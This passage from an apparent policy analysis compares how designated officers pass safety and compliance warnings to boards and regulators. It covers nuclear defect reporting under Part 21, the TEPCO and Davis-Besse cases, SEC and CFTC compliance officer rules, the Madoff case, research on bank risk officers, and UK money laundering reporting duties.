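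The rule calls a departure from the technical requirements a deviation. A deviation becomes a reportable defect if an evaluation finds that it could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. The company does this evaluation itself, and it takes up most of the period the rule allows.

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes reactor valves finds that a batch does not meet the specification. She completes the document recording the problem on Monday 2 March 2026. The table shows the latest date for each later step if the valves turn out to be dangerous.

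| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer completes the document ("discovery") | – | 2 March | 0 |
| Company finishes its evaluation | 60 days from discovery | 1 May | 60 |
| Company informs a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation | 8 May | 67 |
| Director notifies the NRC by fax or telephone | 2 days after being informed | 10 May | 69 |
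| Director sends a written report | 30 days after being informed | 7 June | 97 |

These dates are outer limits. The company must evaluate the problem and inform the director as soon as practicable, so a firm that understood the danger within a week could not properly wait until May. Even so, the NRC might not learn of a dangerous valve until 69 days after the engineer wrote it down. SB 53 normally gives an AI developer only 15 days to report a critical safety incident, although an incident is easier to recognise than a defect that has not yet caused trouble.

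If the evaluation will take more than 60 days, the company must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days that describes the problem and gives a completion date. The rule does not limit how late that date can be. If a supplier cannot do the evaluation, perhaps because it does not know where the customer will install the valve, it has five working days to tell its customers so that they can do it.

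Part 21 is weakest before the first deadline, because the clock starts only at "discovery", which the rule defines as completing the document that identifies the problem. If the engineer mentions the valves in the corridor and her manager tells her not to write it up, the clock does not start. The executives' personal duty starts later still, when the information reaches them. This gives them an incentive to stay ignorant, the same one the British banking commission complained about. To offset it, Part 21 requires the company to have procedures that bring the result of the evaluation to a director, and the company can face a penalty if it does not follow the rule.

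The rule also requires companies to keep their evaluations of all deviations, including evaluations that found no danger, for at least five years and to let the NRC inspect them. An inspector can therefore look for warnings that a company examined and dismissed, which few of the other regimes make possible. Companies must also post the law, the rule and their own procedures prominently wherever the work takes place. If posting all of these is impractical, they can post the law with a notice that names the person to whom employees can report.

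Under Part 21, a director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty up to the limit in the Atomic Energy Act, which is now more than $300,000 per violation after adjustment for inflation. This provision covers people whom the NRC's general rules on deliberate misconduct do not reach. Willful violations can also be crimes. The Part 21 standard is narrower than the British duty of responsibility, which does not depend on knowledge, and does not cover executives who are merely careless.

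The personal duty matters less at operating power stations, where directors and responsible officers satisfy it if the plant's operator evaluates defects and reports them under the NRC's ordinary event-reporting rules. Those rules set much shorter deadlines than Part 21, requiring telephone reports of serious events within one, four or eight hours, but they put the duty on the company. Part 21 therefore adds most at suppliers, which have no control room for the NRC to watch and might otherwise have a commercial reason to say nothing.

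The threat to directors depends on protection for employees, because a director cannot pass on a problem that an engineer was too afraid to record. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing employees who raise safety concerns with their employer or the NRC. An employee who is punished for doing so can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. The NRC can also fine the company or act against its licence. The rule also forbids employment agreements that discourage staff from going to the NRC.

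### TEPCO's inspection records

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a former inspector for General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government about a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). He had found cracks in the reactor's steam dryer during a 1989 inspection, and he said TEPCO had the record altered to hide them. On 29 August 2002 the regulator announced that it was investigating 29 possible cases of falsified or concealed inspection results at 13 reactors across all three of TEPCO's nuclear plants.

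Many people had known about the falsified records, which concerned equipment that TEPCO's maintenance staff inspected with the help of contractors. The practice lasted for years. Japan had no agreed standard for how large a crack could safely be in a reactor already in use, so reporting one could mean a long shutdown and an argument about whether the part still had to be as good as new. The engineers mostly believed that the cracks were harmless, and they hid them partly because they trusted their own judgement more than the rule.

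The law required TEPCO to have chief reactor engineers in post throughout this period, yet it was a former employee of the contractor who made the disclosure. The engineers' authority over operating staff was of little use because the problem was in the maintenance records, not in how anyone ran the reactor. It is hard to say how much any particular chief engineer knew. If they knew, they put loyalty to the plant above their duty, and if they did not, the law had given them power over the control room without ensuring that they saw inspection results.

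The warning also stalled after it reached the government. Officials took about two years to make the matter public, and during their inquiries they let TEPCO learn who Sugaoka was. The case moved faster once General Electric began to cooperate. Japan had only recently introduced a system for nuclear workers to report violations to the government, after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and the handling of this early case would not have encouraged others to use it.

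TEPCO's president, its chairman and three other senior figures resigned. The regulator ordered one reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to shut for a year over falsified containment leak tests, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Parliament made operators' own inspections a legal duty, raised fines for companies and provided for standards on judging cracks. The standards dealt with a cause that another officer could not have removed, because they let an engineer report a small crack without automatically conceding that the reactor had to stay shut.

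### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2001, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. That August, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors about the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February.

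In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding back coolant at around 150 times atmospheric pressure.

Nobody seems to have known about the hole before then, but engineers and managers had known for years that boric acid was collecting on the lid. They also knew the deposits stopped them from inspecting all of it. Photographs from the shutdown in 2000 show rust-coloured deposits running out of the openings around the lid's edge. Staff had proposed cutting larger openings for inspection and cleaning as early as 1990, but the company repeatedly put the work off, much as the Herald's owners had put off the indicator lights. In letters to the NRC in autumn 2001, FirstEnergy described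 the earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been.

The NRC's ordinary reporting deadlines were little help because there was no recorded finding of corrosion to trigger them. The company had a series of symptoms, each of which could be treated as a housekeeping problem. The warning was not passed on because employees gave an assurance that they had inspected the lid instead of reporting that they could not see all of it.

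In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy's subsidiary $5.45 million, then the NRC's largest penalty. In 2006 the subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted an engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, and an engineering manager, David Geisen, over the statements to the NRC, and acquitted a contractor. Siemaszko and Geisen received probation. None of the three defendants was a director or the head of the company.

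Geisen's case also shows how much depends on the word "knowingly". The judge allowed the jury to convict if it found that he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC had separately barred him from nuclear work for five years under a rule that required actual knowledge. Its licensing board set the ban aside in 2009 because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false. Part 21's penalty for directors sets a similarly high bar, so it would be difficult to punish an executive who deliberately avoided asking how well his staff had inspected the lid.

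Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years while the company replaced the lid and much of the plant's management. The NRC ordered regular lid inspections at all similar reactors, so it no longer had to rely on operators' accounts of their past inspections. It also required outside assessments of Davis-Besse's safety culture and later added safety culture to its general oversight of plants.

### What inspectors and licences add

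The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power station, normally at least two. These resident inspectors work at the plant every day, read its internal problem reports and attend its meetings. The company must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and make sure staff do not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at one site, usually to seven years, to stop them from growing too close to the people they watch.

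This deals with several of the designated officer's weaknesses. The company does not hire the inspector, set his pay or decide his promotions, and he can compare a report with the equipment it describes. An engineer who doubts her manager can also talk to the inspector instead of writing to a distant agency. German authorities get some of the same benefit from frequent inspections by their own staff and outside experts, which BMUKN says give them highly detailed knowledge of the plants.

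But resident inspectors add less when they share the operator's assumptions, as they did at Davis-Besse. A 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had known of symptoms, including the boric acid deposits, but had not recognised their significance. The inspectors were independent and had access, but they had no reason to think the deposits were more than a nuisance, because neither the industry nor the NRC expected acid to remove that much steel from the lid.

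A licence gives the regulator the power to stop the plant, which an inspector or a safety officer cannot supply alone. It also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which should have to show that its reactor is safe. If the company cannot say what is under the deposits, that is a reason to shut down and look. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had in effect reversed this burden at Davis-Besse by wanting absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act, and that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The power to stop a plant helps only if the regulator will use it before the evidence is complete.

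Condition 13 of British nuclear site licences requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. The operator must send the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear regulator, a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable and give its reasons. The regulator therefore learns of the disagreement without an adviser having to go over the company's head. If a similar rule had applied at Davis-Besse, and a committee had backed the engineers who wanted better access to the reactor lid, the NRC could have learned of the company's refusal years before the hole appeared, though it would still have had to understand why the request mattered.

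## Compliance and risk officers who report to the board

Every US investment fund must have a chief compliance officer who cannot be removed without the approval of the fund's board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created this requirement in December 2003, after finding that fund managers were overruling their own compliance staff and that the funds' directors were not hearing about it.

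### Why fund directors did not hear

A mutual fund usually has a board of directors but no employees. An investment adviser, normally a separate company with its own owners, picks the investments and runs the fund for a fee. The directors are supposed to look after the fund's investors, while the adviser also has an interest in its own profits.

In 2003 the SEC and state authorities found that some advisers had let favoured clients trade in and out of funds at other investors' expense. One method, called market timing, took advantage of out-of-date prices. Suppose a fund holds Japanese shares worth $100 million at the last Tokyo prices, and news since then has made them worth $102 million. A trader who puts in $10 million at the old price gets one-eleventh of a fund now worth $112 million, or about $10.18 million. The trader gains about $180,000, which the existing investors lose. The adviser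 may allow this if the trader also brings it other business.

The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, which adopted the new rules, describes advisers who let harmful trading continue after compliance staff and portfolio managers had pointed it out. These employees worked for the adviser, and some may have had no access to the fund's directors. Others may have felt unable to approach the directors once their bosses had decided the matter.

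Some fund management companies asked the SEC to let them keep several compliance managers at different firms, without board approval. The SEC refused because it believed this arrangement had contributed to the abuses.

### What Rule 38a-1 requires

Rule 38a-1, in the text printed by the SEC (2016), requires each fund to designate one individual to administer its compliance policies. The board must approve the officer's appointment and pay. It can remove the officer at any time, and nobody else can without its approval. Each of these decisions needs the approval of the board as a whole and of a majority of its independent directors, meaning those without disqualifying ties to the fund or its adviser. The adviser therefore cannot remove an officer by persuading only the directors who work for it.

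At least once a year, the officer must give the board a written report on how the compliance policies of the fund and its main service providers have worked, what has changed and what the officer thinks should change. The report must also describe every "material compliance matter" since the last one, meaning anything the board would reasonably need to know to oversee compliance. This includes breaches of securities law or the fund's own policies, and weaknesses in how those policies are designed or carried out, so the officer may have to report a weakness before it has harmed anybody.

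The officer must also meet the independent directors separately at least once a year. The SEC wanted the officer and directors to be able to talk freely, including about whether the fund's managers were cooperating. Because the meeting is compulsory, the officer doesn't have to request it, which would signal that something is wrong.

The last protection is a ban on undue influence. Officers, directors and employees of the fund, its adviser or its principal underwriter (the firm that distributes its shares) may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the compliance officer in doing the job. The ban also covers people acting under their direction. It addresses a problem that secure tenure cannot solve, because managers can hide information from the board by lying to the officer.

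The SEC did not require the officer to work only for the fund, and expected many to be employees of the adviser. It argued that an outsider would depend almost entirely on information filtered through the adviser's senior management, whereas an insider could get information directly from a trading desk. Managers would also be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC accepted that an officer employed by the adviser would have a conflict of interest, but relied on the board's control over the post to offset it.

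This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the officer answering to both the fund's directors and the adviser. The rule protects the officer's responsibilities at the fund but not any other job at the adviser, where the officer may hope for promotion. The directors who control the post are part-time and get much of what they know about the fund from the adviser.

The rule does less to ensure that warnings arrive quickly. A problem that arises just after one annual report could go unreported until the next, nearly a year later. The SEC expected the officer to keep the board informed of significant events as they happened, but the rule sets no deadline for this. It also doesn't require the officer to report anything to the SEC. The fund must keep the annual reports for at least five years, so SEC examiners can read them later, but by then it may be too late to act on a warning.

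### Advisers and swap dealers

The SEC adopted a much less demanding rule for investment advisers at the same time. Rule 206(4)-7 requires an adviser to have written compliance policies, review them every year and designate a chief compliance officer. According to FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, which reproduces the rule, the officer need only be a "supervised person", a category that includes the firm's partners, directors and employees. The SEC said the officer should be competent and senior enough to make others follow the policies, but it did not give boards a say in the appointment.

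A practical reason for the difference is that many advisers are small firms with one or two owners and no independent directors, so there may be nobody suitable to receive a report. Unit investment trusts pose a similar problem under Rule 38a-1 because they have no board. The rule gives the board's role to the trust's principal underwriter or depositor, which is the kind of firm the officer is supposed to check.

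The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets and most swaps, relies instead on a direct line to the regulator. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate. The CFTC's Rule 3.3 covers firms that deal in swaps and firms that handle customers' futures trades. Under the CFTC (2013) text, either the board or the "senior officer", meaning the chief executive or an equivalent, appoints the compliance officer, approves the officer's pay and can remove the officer. A firm can therefore comply while leaving the compliance officer entirely dependent on one executive. The compliance officer can, however, require a meeting with the board or the senior officer, depending on which one he or she reports to.

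The officer's annual report must go to the CFTC within 90 days of the end of the firm's financial year. The compliance officer or the chief executive must certify, under penalty of law, that the report is accurate and complete in all material respects to the best of his or her knowledge and reasonable belief. The report must describe any material breaches and what the firm did about them, as well as the money and staff the firm has set aside for compliance and whether they fall materially short. A chief executive who refuses the compliance department's request for more staff therefore knows that the regulator may learn of the refusal from the report.

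The CFTC tells firms in its guidance that a report recommending no improvements may raise doubts about whether the review was adequate. This removes some of the temptation to send such a report. But the firm's board or chief executive sees the report first, and an officer who depends on the chief executive may soften the wording without being asked.

| Feature | Fund (Rule 38a-1) | Adviser (Rule 206(4)-7) | Swap dealer (Rule 3.3) |
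|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the officer and approves the pay | Board approves both, including a majority of independent directors | Firm appoints; no rule on pay | Board or chief executive |
| Who can remove the officer | Board only, including a majority of independent directors | No restriction | Board or chief executive only |
| Annual report by the officer | To the board | None required | To the board or chief executive, any audit committee, and the CFTC |
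| Required meeting | Separately with independent directors, yearly | None | With the board or chief executive, yearly and whenever the officer chooses |
| Ban on undue influence | Yes | No | No |

No rule in the table combines the fund officer's job security with the swap dealer's report to the regulator. The SEC's rule for dealers in security-based swaps comes a little closer. It requires a certified annual report that goes to the board, the audit committee and the senior officer before the SEC receives it (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), which makes it harder for a chief executive to keep the report from the directors.

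### Peter Madoff

Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York collapsed in December 2008, when the money he claimed to be investing for clients turned out not to exist. He had been using some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals. His brother Peter was the firm's chief compliance officer from 1969 until the collapse.

Peter Madoff wrote compliance documents stating that he had regularly reviewed trading in the advisory business, but he never did the reviews, according to the Justice Department's *Peter Madoff, Former Chief Compliance Officer And Senior Managing Director* (2012). He also helped prepare false filings that made the business look as if it had a few sophisticated clients and far less money than it did. The SEC (2012) alleged that he produced stacks of manuals, annual review reports and certifications, but that the firm never put any of the policies into practice.

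He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and falsifying records, and in December 2012 a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison. He denied knowing about the fraud itself. He told the court he had believed his brother was a brilliant trader, as Reuters' *Bernard Madoff brother pleads guilty in Ponzi case* reported. If that is true, the case is more useful, because it shows that an officer who trusted the boss could sign off for years on trades that never took place.

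Almost every protection in Rule 38a-1 was missing. There was no independent board to approve the compliance officer's appointment, ask him in private what he had checked or replace him. The compliance officer, Peter, should have been checking his brother Bernard, who owned the firm and paid him. According to the Justice Department, Peter received about $15.7 million from Bernard and Bernard's wife under sham loan agreements, and $16.8 million from two sham trades.

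The Madoff case is a poor test of Rule 206(4)-7 because the firm registered as an investment adviser only in August 2006. It also shows that a direct line to the regulator would not have been enough. Peter Madoff sent the SEC false information, and SEC staff did not properly follow up warnings from others, chiefly Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another firm who repeatedly told the agency that the reported returns were impossible.

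A better-placed officer might have asked to see the securities. The SEC's main response, in December 2009, was to make that check depend less on the officer. It tightened its rules for advisers that hold their clients' assets, and many of them must now have an independent accountant make a surprise visit each year to verify that the assets exist.

### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

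Little research has examined the outcomes of having fund compliance officers. Researchers have studied chief risk officers at banks much more closely, because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit many banks at once and allowed comparisons between them. A chief risk officer oversees risks across all of a bank's businesses, including risks that no law forbids. The job is broader than compliance, but it raises the same question of whom the officer reports to.

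The most direct evidence comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). The paper relates how North American banks were organised in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, to their share returns and return on equity (profit as a proportion of shareholders' money) from July 2007 to December 2008. It had complete data on basic governance for 372 banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures. Those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the other banks in the sample.

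They argue that a chief executive who wants growth may conflict with a risk officer who wants restraint, and that the chief executive will win if the officer reports to him. Merely having the structures did not seem to help, since most of the other features of risk governance they tested had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis.

This finding calls for some caution. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a chief risk officer on the executive board, so comparisons among banks with powerful risk officers probably rest on small groups. The study covers a single 18-month crisis, and it measures how shareholders fared, not whether warnings reached the directors. A bank could have lost less because its risk officer stopped a bad investment or because it was a cautious lender in a quiet part of the country.

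Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009, using an index that combined the chief risk officer's standing within the company with the quality of the board's oversight of risk.

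The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in the company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next. Higher scores were associated with better share returns only in the crisis years, which may explain why investors do not press for strong risk officers in good times. The index combines several features, so the results do not show how much the reporting line contributed.

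A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), points the other way. The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined more than 150 large American banks from the mid-1990s to 2010. They found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the newer and riskier kinds of derivatives (the family of contracts that includes swaps). They proposed that the new officers sought the highest return for a given amount of measured risk, which favored these derivatives, and that traders and their managers may have become less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk.

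The second reason should worry anyone designing such a post, because a company can end up less safe, even with a competent safety officer, if having one makes every manager a little less careful.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had created the post, Aebi and his colleagues at whom the officer answered to, and Ellul and Yerramilli at how much standing the officer had. A bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy its regulators and then ignore the officer's advice. The researchers also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold a lot of derivatives without its share price crashing.

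### Why the correlation may not show cause

Risk officers were not randomly assigned to these banks, and Ellul and Yerramilli describe two ways this could mislead a researcher. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, so that the officer gets credit for the bank's existing caution. Or a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer first, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

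They found some evidence of both. Banks with larger derivatives businesses had higher scores, as the second account predicts. This could also explain part of the 2017 finding, since a bank about to expand in derivatives has an obvious reason to appoint someone to watch them. But banks that suffered badly in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not improve it more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting difference in culture.

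Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to account for lasting differences between banks, and a higher score was still linked to lower tail risk. This method does not account for a bank that becomes more cautious. A new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the officer would appear to have caused a fall in risk that the chief executive had ordered. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they still described the possible explanations as very difficult to separate.

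Later research on American banks between 2003 and 2018 found no sign that those with a risk committee fared better in the financial crisis than those without one. Banks with a committee had equally volatile share prices, no fewer impaired assets, and a lower return on assets. This should lower expectations of what a new committee will achieve on its own. It does not contradict the finding about reporting lines, because a bank can have a risk committee that does not hear from a risk officer independent of the chief executive.

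Rules that the US Federal Reserve adopted in 2014 require the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. This lets the officer take part in running the bank and still reach the board without going through the chief executive.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company was subject to these rules, had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. It was then losing heavily on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising rates, management changed the models' assumptions. A chief risk officer's reporting line to the board is useless while the post is vacant, and neither the directors nor the regulator treated the vacancy as the emergency it was.

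### Should compliance officers be personally liable?

A board that can dismiss the officer has some leverage over one who stays silent. The SEC can go further by bringing a case against the officer personally, which can lead to a fine or a ban from the industry. Compliance officers have objected to this for years. The threat could affect escalation by making them either bolder or more defensive.

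In a November 2015 speech, Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the agency generally charged compliance officers in three situations: when they took part in misconduct unrelated to their compliance job, when they misled or obstructed the SEC, and when they showed a "wholesale failure" to carry out their responsibilities. Hardly anyone defends officers in the first two situations, and Peter Madoff's false records would have justified charges under any standard. The dispute is over the third, in which the officer may have done nothing dishonest.

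Two cases from earlier in 2015 had started the quarrel. In one, a fund manager at the asset management company BlackRock had founded a family energy business, which formed a joint venture with a coal company. The coal company became the largest holding in a fund he managed. BlackRock knew about his outside business but did not tell the fund's directors about the conflict. It paid $12 million, and its former chief compliance officer, Bartholomew Battista, paid $60,000. The SEC found that Battista had caused the firm's failure to adopt adequate policies on employees' outside activities. It also found that he had caused the funds' failure to tell their boards, as Rule 38a-1 required, about the manager's breaches of BlackRock's investment policy.

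In the other case, the president of SFX, a firm that managed money for professional athletes, had stolen about $670,000 from clients. The firm's compliance officer, Eugene Mason, paid a $25,000 penalty for, among other things, failing to carry out its policy of reviewing money moving through client accounts.

Daniel Gallagher, one of the SEC's five commissioners, voted against both settlements. He argued that Rule 206(4)-7 makes the adviser responsible for adopting and implementing policies, and that the SEC was drifting towards strict liability for compliance officers, which would hold them liable even when they were not at fault. He feared that officers would respond by taking less responsibility for compliance policies. Another commissioner, Luis Aguilar, replied that the SEC had brought very few cases against people whose only job was compliance. Many of the compliance officers it had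 charged were also owners or senior executives of their firms.

The New York City Bar Association and several industry groups tried to give the third category firmer edges in June 2021. Their proposed framework would have the SEC ask a series of questions before charging an officer with wholesale failure:

- Did the officer make a good-faith effort to do the job?
- Was the failure about something central to the firm's compliance programme?
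- Did it last a long time, or did the officer have several chances to fix it?
- Did it concern a specific legal duty, and had the SEC given guidance on the subject?
- Did a lack of money, staff or authority get in the officer's way?

The last question matters most for an independent officer. If the SEC does not ask it, the agency could punish an officer who reported a problem but had no power to correct it, while the executive who refused the money goes unpunished.

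The framework does not bind the SEC but has had some influence there. In 2022 Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had worked on the 2003 rules as a staff lawyer, used the framework's questions to explain why she supported charges against the compliance officer of a small adviser. In October 2023 Gurbir Grewal, then head of enforcement, repeated the three categories and said the SEC did not second-guess judgements that compliance staff made in good faith after reasonable inquiry. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, took a narrower position in 2022, saying it would charge a compliance officer with failing to supervise only if the firm had given the officer supervisory duties, since the job by itself is advisory. In UK finance, by contrast, the head of compliance is a senior manager and has personal duties from the day of appointment.

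Critics say liability drives good people out of the profession. This is plausible, because a compliance officer usually earns much less than the traders and executives he or she checks, gets no share of the profit from a risky decision, and may never work in the industry again after an SEC case. Surveys regularly find that compliance officers worry about liability, but it would take data on resignations, unfilled vacancies and the quality of applicants to show that it has made firms worse at compliance. The best-known American penalty on a compliance officer, against Thomas Haider of MoneyGram, arose under money laundering law, so it may influence opinion about SEC cases that are much milder.

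Defenders of personal liability reply that it can give an officer more influence inside the firm. An officer who tells the chief executive "I could lose my licence if I sign this" can object without having to win a debate about risk. Abolishing liability would remove that argument and protect officers who ignore problems as fully as those who try to fix them and fail.

What the officer is liable for probably matters more than how often the SEC brings a case. If officers are liable only for what they know, they have a reason to avoid finding out, as bank executives and nuclear directors do. If they are liable for never looking, or for hiding what they found, they have a reason to investigate and report. The City Bar's framework mostly takes the second approach. So do the SEC's cases against Battista, whom it faulted for a report that the boards never received, and Mason, whom it faulted for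 reviews he did not make. A rule protecting officers who had told the board in writing, even if the board did nothing, would make the incentive to report clearer.

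## Money laundering reporting officers and their personal duty to report to the state

Each time a colleague raises a suspicion, a British money laundering reporting officer has to decide whether to report it to the authorities, and can go to prison for wrongly withholding it. This is the strongest direct line to a regulator of any designated officer in the comparison. The compliance officer of an American fund does not have to report to the SEC, and a swap dealer's compliance officer sends the CFTC one report a year.

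The duty comes from the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which covers banks, casinos, estate agents, accountants and many lawyers. The Act calls the person who receives reports of suspicions the "nominated officer". In a financial firm this is normally the money laundering reporting officer, who also needs approval as a senior manager.

### One suspicious payment

Suppose a café's bank account usually takes in about £3,000 a week. In late May 2026 it receives £60,000 from four people with no obvious link to the business, and on Monday 1 June the owner asks the bank to send £58,000 abroad. The clerk handling the request thinks this is odd.

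*Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002) applies to anyone in a regulated business who knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that another person is laundering money, and who has information that could help to identify that person or find the money. They must tell either the nominated officer or the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against organised crime, "as soon as is practicable". The official *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Commentary on Sections* (2002) calls the reasonable-grounds standard a negligence test, so an employee who noticed nothing can still be guilty. However, an employee who suspected nothing has a defence if the employer never provided the required training.

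The nominated officer looks into the suspicion on Tuesday. Regulations from 2017 require her to consider it alongside other relevant information the bank holds, such as the account's history. If she learns that the owner has just sold his car to one of the four people and borrowed from the others, she may reasonably decide there is nothing to report.

If the reporting officer still has grounds for suspicion, the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 331* (2002) makes it a crime for her not to report to the NCA as soon as practicable. She must pass on the information behind the suspicion, along with the customer's identity and the whereabouts of the money if the clerk disclosed them. Reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough here too, so she can't escape liability by avoiding the question, unlike an American nuclear director, whose penalty depends on actual knowledge. She can plead a reasonable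 excuse, but not the clerk's defence about training. A court must also consider whether she followed Treasury-approved guidance.

Her report, known as a suspicious activity report, doesn't by itself allow the bank to send the money. Anyone who moves what they know or suspect to be the proceeds of crime can face up to 14 years in prison for money laundering. The officer therefore asks the NCA for consent, which the agency now calls a "defence against money laundering". The NCA has seven working days to reply, starting on the working day after the request. If she sends it on Tuesday 2 June, the deadline is Thursday 11 June. If the NCA has not refused by then, the bank can make the payment.

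If the NCA refuses on the last day, the bank must normally hold the payment until 11 July, which is 31 days including the day of refusal, while investigators seek a court order over the money. A court can extend the hold by up to 186 days. Most decisions come before the last day. The average was 2.8 days in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary of official figures by a regulator of lawyers. The officer commits a separate offence if she lets colleagues go ahead without consent when she knows or suspects that the payment is laundering.

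Meanwhile the café owner keeps ringing to ask where his money is. If staff tell him about the report and this is likely to prejudice an investigation, they commit an offence called tipping off, which carries up to two years in prison. The ban protects the investigation, but it can leave an innocent customer waiting weeks without an explanation.

Failing to report carries a longer maximum sentence of five years for both the clerk and the officer. Prosecutors had seldom brought such cases by June 2021, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021). The Law Society's *Prosecution of 'failure to disclose' offences* recounts that Lord Goldsmith, then attorney general, said when Parliament debated the Act that prosecutors would use the offence only where somebody had planned or carried out laundering. The Crown Prosecution Service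 dropped that restriction in June 2021. It can now charge an employee under section 330 even if it lacks the evidence to show that any laundering took place.

### The officer decides, not the chief executive

Under section 331, the officer who receives a suspicion doesn't need approval from the chief executive or anyone else in the firm to report it, and is personally liable for failing to make a required report. The FCA's rules support this by requiring firms to give the officer enough authority, independence, resources and access to information to do the job.

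A chief executive who wants to keep a rich customer can argue with the officer, but can't take over the decision or the criminal risk. The officer can refuse by pointing out that failing to report would be a crime, a stronger argument than the fund compliance officer's about losing a licence. The clerk also has some protection against a weak officer, because section 330 allows the clerk to report directly to the NCA.

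The chief executive may decide the officer's pay and staffing. The officer's special duty under section 331 applies only to information that colleagues report to her, while the ordinary duty under section 330 covers anything she notices herself. If colleagues report nothing and she looks at little, she may not have to decide whether to report anything to the state.

### Steven Smith at Sonali Bank

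This is roughly what happened at Sonali Bank (UK), a Bangladeshi bank's small subsidiary with six British branches. Steven Smith became its reporting officer and compliance officer in February 2011, a few months after the regulator had found serious failings in the bank's controls. When the regulator returned in January 2014, it found serious failings again.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) describes Smith as an officer with wide duties and not enough time. He was also the data protection officer, did some company secretarial work and took minutes at board and audit committee meetings, which could last all day. He got an assistant in 2011. In March 2013 the bank let him recruit another person, but nobody joined until January 2014. In 2013 auditors found that his department had reviewed 17 trade finance files when the bank's procedures required 75. He planned regular branch visits every year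 but made none until after the regulator's 2014 visit.

The daily reports that Smith's department used to look for suspicious transfers covered only one of the bank's two systems for sending money abroad, but Smith assumed they covered both. When he reviewed trade finance deals, he decided how many files to examine but let the department under review choose which ones.

Staff reported very few suspicions to him. He called this "surprising" in his annual reports but did not find out why. At a board meeting in January 2013, a director asked whether the low number worried him, and he replied that branch staff were fully aware of their responsibilities. The bank later reviewed its customer files and a sample of transfers, and submitted another 243 reports.

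Smith had access to the board, since he sat in its meetings taking notes. He told the audit committee about weaknesses he had found in December 2011 but did not raise them when the board discussed money laundering. In his annual reports for 2011 and 2012, he confirmed that his resources were appropriate. The FCA accepted that he had seriously lacked management support, but it listed several steps he could have taken and did not take adequately: pressing senior managers and keeping a record, going to the board or its committees, alerting the auditors, asking for independent advice, using his annual report, or telling the FCA in confidence.

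In October 2016 the FCA fined him £17,900, after a 30% discount for settling early, and banned him from compliance and money laundering reporting posts. This was a regulatory penalty for poor management of his area, not a prosecution under section 331. The FCA also fined the bank £3,250,600 and stopped it from taking deposits from new customers for 168 days.

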